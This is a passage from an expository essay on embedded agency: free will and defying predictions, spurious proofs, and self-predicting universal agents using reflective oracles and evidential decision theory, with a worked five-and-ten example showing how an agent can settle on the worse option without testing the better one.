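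*Architects of Our Own Experience* (Evans, 2024) sets out an argument against free will that Jennan Ismael opposes. If the past and the laws of nature determine our actions, and we control neither, then we don't control our actions. Ismael replies that the laws are patterns that our actions contribute to, and don't force us to do anything. She also argues that we are free to defy predictions. If someone tells you that you will take the five, you can treat that as one more fact to consider, and take the ten. Even in a deterministic world, a predictor may be unable to tell you a correct prediction of what you will do.

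This resembles the remedy for spurious proofs, in which the agent defies any proof about its own action. MIRI's essay describes how a predictor can control an agent that tends to go along with what it hears. If several predictions would each come true once announced, the predictor can choose which one to announce. An agent that decides in advance how it will respond to each possible announcement can use this to its own advantage.

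### Universal agents that predict themselves

Recent formal work studies idealised agents that consider every computable hypothesis about the world and give simpler ones more weight. In older versions of this theory, the agent was outside the world it predicted. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose hypotheses are about whole "universes", which generate its actions as well as its observations. The agent combines these universes into a mixture $\rho$. After a history $h$, it uses the mixture to predict its next action, $\rho(a \mid h)$, and what it would observe after each action, $\rho(o \mid h,a)$.

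An agent like this needs hypotheses about a world that contains it, but its actions depend on those hypotheses. One way to avoid this circularity is to use a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the same oracle. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) combines a predictor of this kind with evidential decision theory. Meulemans and colleagues extend the oracle approach and add their own construction.

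Their agent also follows evidential decision theory, and it updates on its own actions as well as its observations. They chose this approach partly because it lets similar agents cooperate, and partly because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily support interventions. In their most idealised version, the agent ignores its forecast of its own action and picks the best plan according to $\rho(o \mid h,a)$. Its self-prediction becomes accurate later, as it observes what it does, whereas an active inference agent's predictions produce its actions.

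Meulemans and colleagues avoid dividing by zero by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the mixture gives every possible history a nonzero probability. Adding one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement. They also prove that the agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities if the mixture gives some weight to the true universe, which includes the agent itself.

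Neither condition guarantees that the agent will take the ten. For example, an agent in a repeated five-and-ten problem might have only three hypotheses. In the first (weight 0.98), it always takes the five and gets \$5. In the second (weight 0.01), a fault makes it take the ten and get nothing in 1% of rounds, and in the rest it takes the five and gets \$5. In the third (weight 0.01), it picks a bill at random and gets a random payoff of \$0, \$5 or \$10. The agent always expects \$5 from the five, but its forecast for the ten changes as it keeps taking the five.

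| Rounds so far, all with the five | Expected payment from the ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | \$4.90 |
| 1 | \$4.47 |
| 2 | \$2.93 |
| 3 | \$0.96 |
| 5 | \$0.03 |

The agent takes the five in the first round because \$5 is slightly more than \$4.90. Each time it gets \$5, the random universe becomes less plausible, so the fault becomes the more likely explanation if it ever takes the ten. The agent therefore grows more pessimistic about the ten without trying it. Planning further ahead wouldn't change its choice, because under each of its hypotheses it would earn at most \$5 a round on average after trying the ten.

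Yet this agent meets both conditions. The random universe provides the grain of uncertainty, and the first hypothesis correctly describes everything that happens, since the agent takes the five every time and gets \$5. The theorem guarantees accurate forecasts only along the history that occurs. Meulemans and colleagues therefore claim only that their agents approach best responses to their own subjective beliefs, and they need further conditions to show more.

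A universal agent would have many more hypotheses, including some in which it takes the ten and gets \$10. Whether it ever tried the ten would depend on how much prior weight it gave those hypotheses relative to ones in which an agent that takes the ten has something wrong with it.
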